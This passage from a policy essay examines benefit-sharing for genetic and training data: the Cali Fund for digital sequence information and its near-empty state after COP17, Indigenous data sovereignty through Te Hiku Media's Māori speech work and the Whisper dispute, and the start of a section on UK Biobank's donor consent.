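Indigenous delegates have gained less from the protocol than governments have. Only about $4 million of the $54 million was for traditional knowledge. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity welcomed the secretariat's assessment but was concerned that progress on such knowledge had been only moderate. It asked for Indigenous peoples to participate fully when governments draw up access procedures. The secretariat found that most countries that report having Indigenous peoples or local communities require their consent, but many have not fully implemented those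 rules. A ministry in Namibia's capital could therefore negotiate good terms for the resin without involving the people who knew its uses.

### Why digital sequences broke the contracts

A laboratory can read the DNA of a microbe from Namibian soil and upload the sequence to a public database, where anyone can download it without contacting Namibia. Such data are called digital sequence information (DSI), but governments have never agreed on a definition. Lawson and colleagues point out that DSI could mean only DNA sequences, or could also include proteins and data about an organism's environment. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) describes how drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies have used these databases for free, and how many have profited from them.

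Some countries extended their laws to cover genetic sequence data. Of the 22 that reported receiving money, 14 have such laws, including India and Brazil. But downloads don't go through customs, and a national authority has little to bargain with once the data are on a server abroad.

The contracts are also designed for products that come from an identifiable resource. Van Vooren and Gevrenova call this exceptional even for physical samples, and it is rarer still for sequences. To design an enzyme for washing powder, a company might compare 20,000 related sequences from 90 countries and end up with one that matches none of them, so no one could sensibly say which country had provided it. In 2022 the Convention's members accepted that it was not practical to track and trace all digital sequence information.

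### A fund that doesn't need tracing

Two years later, in Cali, Colombia, they adopted a different system. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) sets up the Cali Fund, to which companies that benefit directly or indirectly from DSI should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. These rates apply to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases, universities and public research institutes don't have to pay. At least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law and circumstances allow.

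A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million under the profit formula and $10 million under the revenue formula. The two formulas give the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. Under either formula, the company doesn't need to know whether a sequence came from Kenya or Norway. It receives a certificate that frees it from any further payment for that year's use of DSI under the scheme.

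But the decision uses "should", not "must". By October 2026 the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix, a British company, gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI, also British, gave $1,000. Two others had pledged another $3,571. A company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit would owe $50,000 under either formula, about seven times what the fund had collected.

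The Cali Fund's income is supposed to cover its running costs, but its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* for 2025 says the scheme's secretariat had not started work for lack of resources. Employees of the Convention's secretariat were filling in part-time.

Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told The Straits Times that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A company that pays $10 million gets no better data than a competitor that pays nothing, because the databases are open to both. The company that pays gets a certificate, but the Cali decision leaves national laws in place, so it could still face a second demand from a country such as Brazil. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation also complains about overlapping laws, and says the scheme is based on a misunderstanding of how drug researchers use data. Landry said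 the small amount raised so far doesn't settle whether the fund will succeed. In October 2026, however, a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage contributions.

Companies also dislike paying a percentage of all their sales. At 0.1% of total revenue, a conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, of which $1 billion comes from products developed with DSI, would owe $50 million, or 5% of its sales of those products. Charging only for the relevant products would be fairer to the conglomerate, but somebody would then have to decide which products had used DSI, which the fund was meant to avoid.

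Van Vooren and Gevrenova cite a draft study for the Convention's secretariat that estimates the scheme could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year. The study suggests that the scheme could reach the top of that range only with clear rules on who pays, what the scheme covers, and whether payment releases a company from national laws.

### What happened at COP17

The Convention's members returned to these problems at COP17, their 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The conference's president proposed a draft decision, which the Convention on Biological Diversity published under the same title as the Cali decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The draft kept the 1% and 0.1% rates, still only as indications. It would set up a working group to develop the scheme further, ask members for their views on what counts as "direct and indirect use", and have the secretariat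 commission a study of alternatives such as a charge on particular products. It would also let the steering committee issue certificates on a trial basis to attract payers.

The draft also let the committee distribute money before the next conference, in 2028, but only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had. The fund would then divide that sum like this:

| Recipients | Basis | Amount |
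|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | Equal shares | $15 million |
| | More to countries with lower incomes | $7.5 million |
| | More to countries with richer biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | Divided among countries in the same way | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Reserved share | $7.5 million |

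The Cali decision listed the geographical origin of sequences as a possible basis for dividing the money, but noted that records of origin were often incomplete. The draft formula leaves origin out, so a country whose microbes supplied many of the sequences in the databases would get no more than an equally poor and biodiverse country that supplied none. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect nature, but the fund would no longer pay anyone for supplying sequences.

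The conference ended on 31 October 2026. Countries approved all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), so the final decision on DSI probably follows the draft closely, although some wording may have changed in the last talks. Carbon Brief still describes the fund as nearly empty. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from other sources, announced around the conference.

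In Yerevan, countries agreed on rules for a permanent body through which Indigenous peoples and local communities can influence the Convention's work. But Power Shift Africa reports that some developed countries resisted naming these groups in the texts and preferred the phrase "actors other than national governments". Brazil, Colombia, Panama and the Democratic Republic of Congo argued for naming them.

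Activists also object that the fund offers money in place of consent. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, insisted on prior informed consent in the *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), published by Forest & Finance, and said that provider countries, Indigenous peoples and local communities need "a real voice" in how others generate, govern and use DSI. Under the old system, a community that didn't want anyone to commercialise its medicinal plant could at least refuse the first collector, but under the Cali Fund it has no say over a company that downloads the plant's sequence and pays its 0.1%.

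### Models trained on public sequences

Biological foundation models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, worked with the chip company Nvidia to train Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 100,000 species. That is close to the scale of GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, also depends on public databases. In *Large Looting Models*, Thomas calls this mass biopiracy, which means taking biological resources without the consent of the people who looked after them, and sees no sign that either system's developers sought consent from the communities that provided the resources.

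The Cali decision's list of sectors that may benefit from digital sequence information (DSI) already includes scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence". Thomas suggests that it may be the first UN decision to acknowledge that AI companies should pay for training data. It is a precedent for charging AI companies, but it doesn't cover the novels and forum posts used to train chatbots.

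Thomas cites a rough calculation that a group of large AI companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, would together have owed the fund between $1.5 billion and $3.74 billion for 2024. None of them paid. At a rate of 0.1%, owing $1.5 billion implies revenue of about $1.5 trillion, and very little of that can have come from genetics. The calculation shows how much a levy on large technology companies could raise, but it is a poor estimate of what they gained from DNA.

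Open models make it hard to say who is using DSI. Suppose a detergent company downloads Evo 2 and designs an enzyme with it. Its scientists may never have opened a genetic database, but the model could not have produced the design without those databases. This looks like indirect use, in which case the company should pay. But a supermarket that sells the detergent also benefits indirectly, and hardly anyone would expect it to pay. The working group would need to decide where between the two the duty to pay ends. A law that charged companies for building on a general-purpose model would have the same difficulty.

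Basecamp Research, a British company, instead built its own database of genetic data, largely through direct agreements with communities, national parks and environmental agencies. It promises them a share of profits from any product. Its database is good evidence that a company can assemble a large training set with permission.

Thomas objects to Basecamp's terms. Much of the money communities now receive is payment for collecting samples, and the company's training in DNA sequencing also helps it get more data. Communities have to trust Basecamp to work out which data led to which product. Investors already value the company for the data it has collected, but the profit share pays communities nothing until a product makes a profit.

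The last objection applies to AI developers generally. A developer can gain billions of dollars in value before it makes any profit, so a contributor with a royalty on profits might wait years to be paid while the shareholders grow rich. Shares in the company would suit the contributor better.

### Which parts of the design would suit training data?

A permit requires someone who can grant it. Namibia, the Khoi and San councils, news publishers and film studios are all easy to identify, and OpenAI already obtains non-public archives from partner organisations. The radio archive has a station that holds the recordings and a small, known community of speakers. It is harder to say who could grant a permit for the heating engineer's posts, because he wrote them but the platform held them, and they make sense only alongside questions from strangers identified by usernames. Lawson and colleagues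 call information "orphaned" when nobody can identify its original owner, and that describes much of the web.

Namibia can also withhold the resin until the company signs. Web contributors couldn't withhold their work, because developers copied it before they knew there was anything to negotiate. They are in a similar position to countries whose sequences are already in open databases. A similar protocol for training data would give contributors bargaining power only over material that developers don't yet have and can't easily replace, such as unpublished archives, private medical records or next year's news.

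Tracing would fail more completely for text than it did for DNA. Lawson and colleagues distinguish following a resource forward, as a courier follows a parcel, from working back from a product to its origin, as a car maker does in a recall. Neither works well once a model has learned from the data, because training mixes the examples together. They hope methods for explaining a model's output might eventually show which data influenced it, and that providers could then share the benefits accordingly. Without such methods, they expect owners to make claims on everything a model produces.

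Separate contracts would then become unworkable. A negotiator who signed one contract every day of the year would need about 274 years to cover each of Evo 2's 100,000 species. If 1,000 providers each asked for 0.1% of revenue, they would take all of it, and GPT-6 Astra's text must have come from far more than 1,000 people. Lawson and colleagues warn of a "tragedy of the anti-commons", in which so many owners can block a resource that nobody makes good use of it.

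The protocol avoids some of this by having states negotiate. Villagers don't have to bargain with Merck alone, and a company deals with one authority instead of every landowner. A government could likewise bargain for its authors, and a country with a distinctive language would have something to sell. But a forum post in English has no clear nationality. The engineer's government may also care more about attracting data centres than about his posts, and if a state demands too much, developers may leave its material out. Speakers of its language would then have worse models, just as some countries seem to have lost research because of strict access rules.

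The pooled levy fits general-purpose models best, because nobody has to trace a sentence or find its author. The Cali Fund's size thresholds would spare small developers, and its flat rates would leave little to negotiate. But the levy would have to be compulsory. The first legally backed payment from one South African tea industry was roughly a hundred times what the voluntary Cali Fund had collected worldwide. Appeals to conscience would probably work no better on AI developers, who compete fiercely. A national parliament could impose a levy on AI revenue without waiting for 196 governments to agree, though it would first have to decide the rate and who gets the money.

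Even a compulsory levy would satisfy only a claim to a share of the benefits. The expert group on dividing the Cali Fund's money was to have 15 members nominated by governments, 7 by Indigenous peoples and local communities, and 4 by other organisations. They had a say in how to spend the money, but not in who may use a sequence. Such a fund would not give the crime novelist what she asked for, which is to keep her books out of models. It might even leave her worse off if developers came to treat the yearly certificate as permission to train on anything.

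Of the four invented cases, the radio archive is closest to what the Nagoya Protocol was meant to cover. A developer that wants good speech data in that language has few other sources. The station may have better recordings than the copies online, and could withhold them unless the developer paid a fee, provided a transcription tool for the local school, and promised that the model wouldn't perform the songs. But the station, or the government if it owned the station, would sign the contract and could sell the families' songs without asking the elders.

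## What do Indigenous peoples claim over data, and can a general-purpose model honour them?

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data from or about their people, lands and knowledge, whoever holds the copies. Under this principle, the radio station would have to ask the elders before selling their families' songs.

### Where the claim comes from

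Indigenous peoples' claim over data rests on self-determination, a people's right to run its own affairs. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, affirms that right. Its Article 31 adds a right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and oral traditions, along with the intellectual property in them. The article doesn't mention data, and the Declaration isn't a binding treaty. But much of that heritage now exists as digital files, and a people can hardly run its own clinics or schools without information about its members. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, covers the link between data and self-determination.

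A people exercises this authority by giving or refusing free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means that nobody may pressure the people to agree, while "prior" and "informed" mean the same as in the Nagoya Protocol. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *EMRIP Statement* (2025) stresses the importance of this consent when outsiders collect data. A people decides together, through its own institutions, whereas a chatbot user who accepts the terms of service agrees only for herself.

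First Nations in Canada set out their claims over data as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A community owns its information collectively, just as a person owns their personal information, and controls how researchers collect and use it. It can also see the data wherever they are held. Possession means keeping the data on the community's own premises or servers, because promises about data are hard to enforce when someone else holds them.

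The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply to Indigenous peoples' data worldwide. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement an older standard, FAIR, under which researchers make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A set of blood tests from Māori patients could be fully FAIR, with clear labels and a standard format, but fail on authority to control because no Māori body had agreed to the research.

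New Zealand has become a centre for this work. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, gives several reasons. Māori make up about 17% of the population, and treaty settlements have given many tribes money and political influence. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures, and many Māori now count data among them. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, define Māori data as data about Māori people, their culture, or environments in which they have rights or interests. Authority over this data may lie with an iwi (a tribe), a hapū (a smaller group within a tribe) or another Māori collective.

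Sovereignty over data often means having access to it. New Zealand's 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, and until fairly recently tribes struggled to get the official data they needed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Māori-run platform called Te Whata gave tribes vaccination rates, which they used to target outreach at particular neighbourhood blocks.

### How it differs from copyright and privacy

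Copyright normally ends some decades after an author's death, but a claim based on data sovereignty doesn't expire, because the community making it still exists. The person who makes a recording also often has more control over it than the people who speak on it. In 1890 a researcher recorded the language of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America. The tribe regained access to the recording only in the 1980s, according to *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026). More recently, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe has sued the Lakota Language Consortium, accusing it of exploiting tribal elders for recordings and then refusing to share them.

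Indigenous claims over data also work less like property than copyright does. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, regards information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. Unlike a novelist, who may sell her copyright to anyone, a guardian can't properly sell what she is keeping for her grandchildren.

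Privacy law mainly protects identifiable individuals, but data without names can be used against a people. After wars in which the British killed thousands of Māori and confiscated their land, colonial officials counted the tribes to see how well assimilation was working. Kukutai gives this example in the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, although the country's Privacy Commissioner wants privacy protection to take account of Māori perspectives on data, according to Tukaki's *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (2026).

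Indigenous peoples' claim to control data about them is much more convincing for recordings, genealogies, health records and ceremonial knowledge than for everything anyone writes about them. Data "about" a people also includes a newspaper report on a corrupt tribal official and a historian's account of a battle, and leaders who could veto either could suppress criticism.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

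Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in Kaitaia, in New Zealand's far north, answers to five local tribes and aims to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. Schools used to shame and beat children for speaking it, and within a generation the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12%. In 1986 the tribunal that hears treaty claims agreed that the language was a taonga, or treasure (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*). Money from a later treaty claim, over radio spectrum, funded Te Hiku's speech research.

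The station has archived its broadcasts since 1990. When its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted to put the archive online, he first got permission from the local tribes. He and Keoni Mahelona, the Hawaiian engineer who became its technology chief, then built their own platform, because they didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube a licence to use the recordings.

They also wanted transcripts, so that learners could look up words as they listened. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe it, and a computer could learn to do so only from speech that somebody had already transcribed. Te Hiku therefore started with text. It chose sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, which many learners could do. The community group that sent in the most recordings would win $5,000. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams received invitations,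 and one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told the speakers that they still owned them.

Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on an open-source model from Mozilla, and it was 86% accurate. Engineers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the transcript of a 100-word recording has six wrong words, three missing and one added, the error rate is 10%.

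*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error rate on Te Hiku's own test fell from 27% to 10% while the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Te Hiku also changed the model's design, so the improvement wasn't due to the extra data alone. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), which reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article, gives the accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

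Te Hiku held back a new version of its model that had a lower overall error rate because it began to write "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so that "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had made the model associate the "h" sound too closely with the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of speech with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages, and released the model once the language specialists were satisfied. Those specialists could stop a release, which nobody in Anthropic's or OpenAI's public consultations could do.

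In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain why Te Hiku also wrote its own test. The Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used public test, has four speakers reading sentences from translated Wikipedia articles, and two of them pronounce the language poorly. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As the model got better at recognising the speech of those four, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have thought the model was deteriorating. But Te Hiku's test favours the far north's variety of Māori, and outsiders can't easily check the error rates because Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's sovereignty.

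### The licence and the refusal to sell

Te Hiku shares its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word that means roughly "guardianship". The licence text from Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform, extends this guardianship to the data, models derived from the data, and tools derived from either. According to Kukutai, anyone who wants access must sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, or building collections of Māori text and speech. Partners who get access to data must pass any benefits back to Māori.

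Ordinary open licences would let anyone use the tools, which would most benefit those who already have engineers and computers. Te Hiku Media objects in its own licence that simply opening access would expose Māori to further, digital colonisation, after earlier colonisation had held back their ability to innovate.

By 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was uncertain whether anyone could enforce it. A New Zealand government lab has adopted the licence as the default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

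Jones says in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that Te Hiku has also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Jones objects to outsiders selling the language back to people whose families lost it through violence at school, and Mahelona compares this to taking land and selling it back. Still, they expect to need large companies one day if phones are to speak te reo, and the licence sets out terms for that.

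### Whisper

OpenAI built a Māori speech recogniser without Te Hiku's archive. In September 2022 it released Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of web audio. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Willison (2023) quotes their main questions, which were where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave anyone the right to make a model from it and release that model openly. OpenAI didn't respond when Context asked for comment.

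In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on terms of use and retraining Whisper without their language. An engineer replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model, because no one else had the training data. He suggested blocking the marker that makes Whisper transcribe in Māori. This would stop the output, but Māori speech would still have shaped the model, and anyone with a copy could remove the block. Mahelona answered that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data were and how OpenAI had got them, and wasn't asking to be given them.

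Māori speech was only about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio, so OpenAI could have left it out with almost no loss to the model's overall performance. Leaving it out would have mostly hurt Māori speakers, which is a good reason to let them decide. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation* reports that Te Hiku got much lower error rates when it fine-tuned Whisper as an experiment. Te Hiku gave up that improvement by saying it wouldn't use such a model in its services.

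### Newer projects

ChatGPT and Claude now answer fluently in the standard Māori of schools and national television. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, objects that developers scraped the training material without asking and that Māori don't own the result. Keegan also wants tools that speak regional dialects. Keegan and a student, Kingsley Eng, built a synthetic voice for one of them, Waikato-Maniapoto.

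Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the voice and was paid. Keegan and Eng recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of her speech, although developers often recommend hundreds of hours. They gave the model rules for how groups of letters sound, so it didn't have to learn them. The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, tried to tell real recordings from synthetic ones, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

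Under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, as a treasure passed down to her through her ancestors. So the university hasn't released it publicly, and Keegan is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi. Google helped pay for the work but set no conditions and took no share in the voice. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting, after which somebody will have to pay for it.

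In North America, Michael Running Wolf leads First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a programme at Mila, a Montreal research institute, to build speech recognition for Indigenous languages. At a Mila gathering in July 2026, students from a related course presented tools that run inside the communities they serve and send nothing outside, according to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*. One was a dental care app that stores health data locally. Running Wolf's speech work is harder than Te Hiku's. He and his wife Caroline have worked on Makah, a Pacific Northwest language with about a dozen remaining speakers, in which one word can express a whole English sentence. Existing methods may not work for it.

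Communities that can't build their own infrastructure can use Mozilla's Data Collective, which hosts datasets on terms that their creators choose, including the licence, who gets access and whether to charge, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. A people could offer recordings free to schools, charge a phone company and refuse everybody else. Mozilla's older Common Voice project, with over a million contributors and 36,000 hours of speech, lets anyone use its recordings for any purpose.

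### What labels and licences can enforce

Traditional Knowledge Labels are digital tags that show where cultural material comes from and how the community wants users to treat it. The Passamaquoddy have applied them to the 1890 recordings, now in the Library of Congress. A related set of ten labels covers research data, including genetic sequences. One indicates that a community is open to commercial use, and another indicates that several communities have rights in the same material.

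These labels have no legal force. They help librarians and researchers who want to respect them, but a crawler may collect a page's text without its label. The New Zealand government lab tries to prevent this by writing the licence into the image, report or video, but a person or program still has to read the licence and act on it.

Provenance records show where data came from and under what conditions. Brown and colleagues say that New Zealand's universities lack the means to track the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori can govern that data. With better records, a developer could learn whom to ask. The records could also help a people prove that data already scraped was theirs, but only if the developer disclosed what it had collected.

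| Tool | Before anyone copies the data | After a crawler has taken them |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Inform users of the community's wishes | Nothing that a court would enforce |
| Provenance records | Show which people to ask | Provide evidence, if the developer discloses its data |
| Community licence | Binds whoever signs it | Doesn't bind a company that never signed, though whoever owns the copyright may be able to sue |
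| The community's own servers | Let it refuse access | Can't recall copies that are already elsewhere |

A people can still complain in public, which sometimes works. According to *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026), the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deleting a dataset is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

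Governments could give these tools more force, but few have. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law. In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations, but Running Wolf points out that their authority ends at the reservation border, and a crawler can collect data from outside it. The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact contains no protections for Indigenous data, as Spotted Elk reports for the news site Grist.

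### Who speaks for a people?

Jones says it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori. But Te Hiku answers to five tribes, not to all Māori, and other Māori have made different choices. Volunteers in New Zealand helped Google add the language to its translator in 2013. The Māori Language Commission, a public body, later helped Microsoft add it to its own translator, according to LocReport's *Microsoft adds Māori to translator* (2019). A company that wanted permission could ask whichever body was most likely to agree.

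Brown and colleagues reply that authority belongs at the level that suits the data. The three iwi would decide about Katipa's voice, without needing a national body. Keegan applies the same idea to future language models, and hopes for a Maniapoto model and a Tūhoe model instead of a single Māori one. This works well for a dialect or a family's songs, but less well for standard te reo, which no tribe could license alone because every tribe uses it.

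Most Māori record at least one tribal affiliation in the census, and the United States recognises 575 tribal nations, each with its own government. Peoples without a recognised government find it harder to show who may sign an agreement about their data. Someone could set up an organisation, claim that it represents them and sell the data. A developer should at least check whether the organisation answers to the people it claims to represent, and whether others dispute its authority.

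Members of Indigenous peoples also disagree among themselves. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, criticised Te Hiku's opposition to Lionbridge, a translation company. Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work but pointed out its conflict of interest, and thought both organisations were helping to revive te reo Māori, an official language of New Zealand that many people had fought for others to share and use.

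Taiuru does, however, warn in Context that peoples without data sovereignty will be "re-colonised". In Whitihiko ki te Ao's *AI and te ao Māori*, Taiuru says the biggest risk of AI is that Māori will not take the lead themselves. Taiuru and Te Hiku agree that Māori have authority over their data but disagree about how to use it. Citizens of every country also disagree about its laws, but few people conclude from this that the country has no right to make them.

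Self-determination doesn't make every collective decision fair to individuals. If the elders kept the songs out of a community-run model, it could still teach the singer's granddaughter the language from the spoken stories, and she could learn the songs from a relative. If they withheld the stories too, she would have a serious complaint, since the language is also hers. A people's claim also seems stronger over inherited songs than over sentences a living adult chooses to record today. A sensible rule would require both kinds of consent for inherited material, as with Katipa's voice, and leave people free to share their own everyday speech.

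### Material that has been public for decades

Much of a model's information about Indigenous peoples comes from books and reports that anyone can read. A people can't make such a book secret again, and it would be unreasonable to forbid a student to quote it. But publication by an outsider doesn't mean the people consented, especially if the outsider took the material under colonial rule.

Azin and colleagues worked in the Canadian Arctic with Inuit partners who considered that data sovereignty covers language and knowledge, including how outsiders write about them. The researchers used language software to find passages on Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages. They used topics developed with Inuit participants and organised the results so that communities could check them before any chatbot relied on them. They didn't try to withdraw the documents. The partners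 also wanted people to be credited, for instance an elder who had coined a new word. So far, though, outside experts have done most of the checking, and the project used commercial AI models to process the text.

Craig goes further and wants to return data to Indigenous communities. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, people are considering how to repatriate data about their land and water and host it there. Repatriation gives a community a copy and a chance to correct it, even when other copies still circulate.

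Credit, correction and access are therefore reasonable demands for old public material, but a general right to refuse is not. Sacred or restricted material is different. If a researcher broke a promise by publishing a ceremony in 1930, its availability in libraries ever since is not a good reason for an AI company to reproduce it.

### Does refusing leave speakers with worse tools?

Running Wolf says that people whose languages new technology doesn't support are shut out of the digital economy. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, points out that a good tool on a community website isn't the same as one on everybody's phone. If a people refuses the large developers and can't build its own tools, its children may use English instead.

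Indigenous scholars and technologists reply that being included doesn't guarantee good tools. Gray and colleagues report that a fluent Navajo speaker found ChatGPT mispronounced real words and invented others. Someone sold an AI-generated book of Ojibwe verbs on Amazon, and a language coordinator warned that learners would have to unlearn its mistakes. Such errors needn't last, since models have improved quickly and can produce fluent Māori. Duncan and colleagues add that carefully prepared data can make up for having less of it. Te Hiku's speech recogniser uses a design with about 120 million parameters, compared with Whisper's 1.55 billion.

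Krystal Tsosie, a Diné geneticist, gives a different answer in BetaKit. She says companies already use her community's data, and often sell back treatments that its members can't afford. The choice is then whether the community governs that use.

These replies are strong for Māori but weaker for smaller peoples. Jason Edward Lewis, co-organiser of the Indigenous AI Network, says that most communities are too small to repeat what Te Hiku did, and a dozen Makah speakers can't record 310 hours in ten days. Related peoples can help one another. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. But Makah has no large related language with a speech recogniser, so its speakers might reasonably use their data sovereignty to accept an outsider's help on terms that Te Hiku would refuse.

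### Which models can honour the claim?

A community-run model can honour these claims almost completely. Te Hiku asked the tribes first, kept the data, chose the test and held back a version that mistranscribed local speech. No other arrangement gives contributors and their communities so much say over how a model behaves, but it is hard to fund and to extend to larger models. New Zealand's government funds Papa Reo for seven years, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, and few governments would do the same. A speech recogniser is also much easier to build than a chatbot, and a community that builds its chatbot on another developer's model depends on whatever data that developer scraped.

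Licensing a dataset to a large developer can honour much of the claim if the right body signs before the data is handed over. The elders could sign alongside the station, and allow training on the stories but not on the songs. Promises about use are harder to keep, because nobody can guarantee that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be used only for the good of one people, as Te Hiku's licence requires.

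A developer could reduce this problem by keeping what a model learns from the licensed data separate. A University of Waikato report on Māori language models describes low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra parameters. A layer might contain a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The developer leaves that grid unchanged and adds the product of two smaller grids, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The model may learn less this way than through full training, but the community could keep the extra parameters on its own server, let approved users load them, and delete them if the developer broke the agreement.

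Developers who train models on the whole web can honour very little of the claim. They collected the data before asking, often can't tell which people a passage concerns, and would have to consult thousands of peoples. Filtering out pages in te reo would still leave English books that describe Māori ceremonies. But these difficulties don't excuse everything. Whisper covers dozens of languages, and asking a representative body about each Indigenous one would have been slow but manageable. Any developer can also disclose which Indigenous-language collections it used, leave out those whose guardians object, and stop its model from performing songs that a people has identified as restricted. None of these measures amounts to free, prior and informed consent, and developers shouldn't describe them that way.

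Most other contributors can't make this claim, because it rests on a people's right to self-determination, which neither the crime novelist nor the members of the heating engineer's forum have. The claim also gives a people authority only over its own language and heritage, not over the medical advice a model gives everyone else. The forum could still borrow the idea of a guardian. If its members elected a few trustees to hold the archive and license it on agreed terms, the platform could no longer sell the engineer's posts without asking anyone who used the forum.

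## What can AI developers learn from how biobanks treat donors?

Biobank donors, who give samples and health records for research, usually have no tribe or language in common, so they are more like the members of the heating engineer's forum than like the Khoi and San. Any claim they have must depend on what they gave and the terms they gave it on. Biobanks have spent decades working out those terms, partly because some donors sued.

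### How UK Biobank works

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank, a charity, invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 to take part. About 500,000 joined, or roughly one in eighteen. Each volunteer visited an assessment centre, answered questions about health and habits, had measurements taken, and gave blood and urine. They also let the charity follow their health through their medical records.

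All UK Biobank volunteers signed a consent form agreeing to health-related research in the public interest, by universities or companies, in Britain or abroad. This is broad consent, which means agreeing to a range of future uses under stated oversight without approving each study. The volunteers also gave up their rights to the samples and accepted that they would earn nothing from any resulting treatment. They allowed research to continue after their deaths, and about 57,000 of them have since died.

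A report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee describes how researchers get access to the biobank's data (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff check that the applicants' institution has a record of health research and isn't under sanctions. The applicants explain their project and why it would benefit the public. An access committee led by the charity's board reviews applications and refers some to an ethics committee or a group of participants for advice. The institution then signs a standard, non-negotiable contract, normally for three years.

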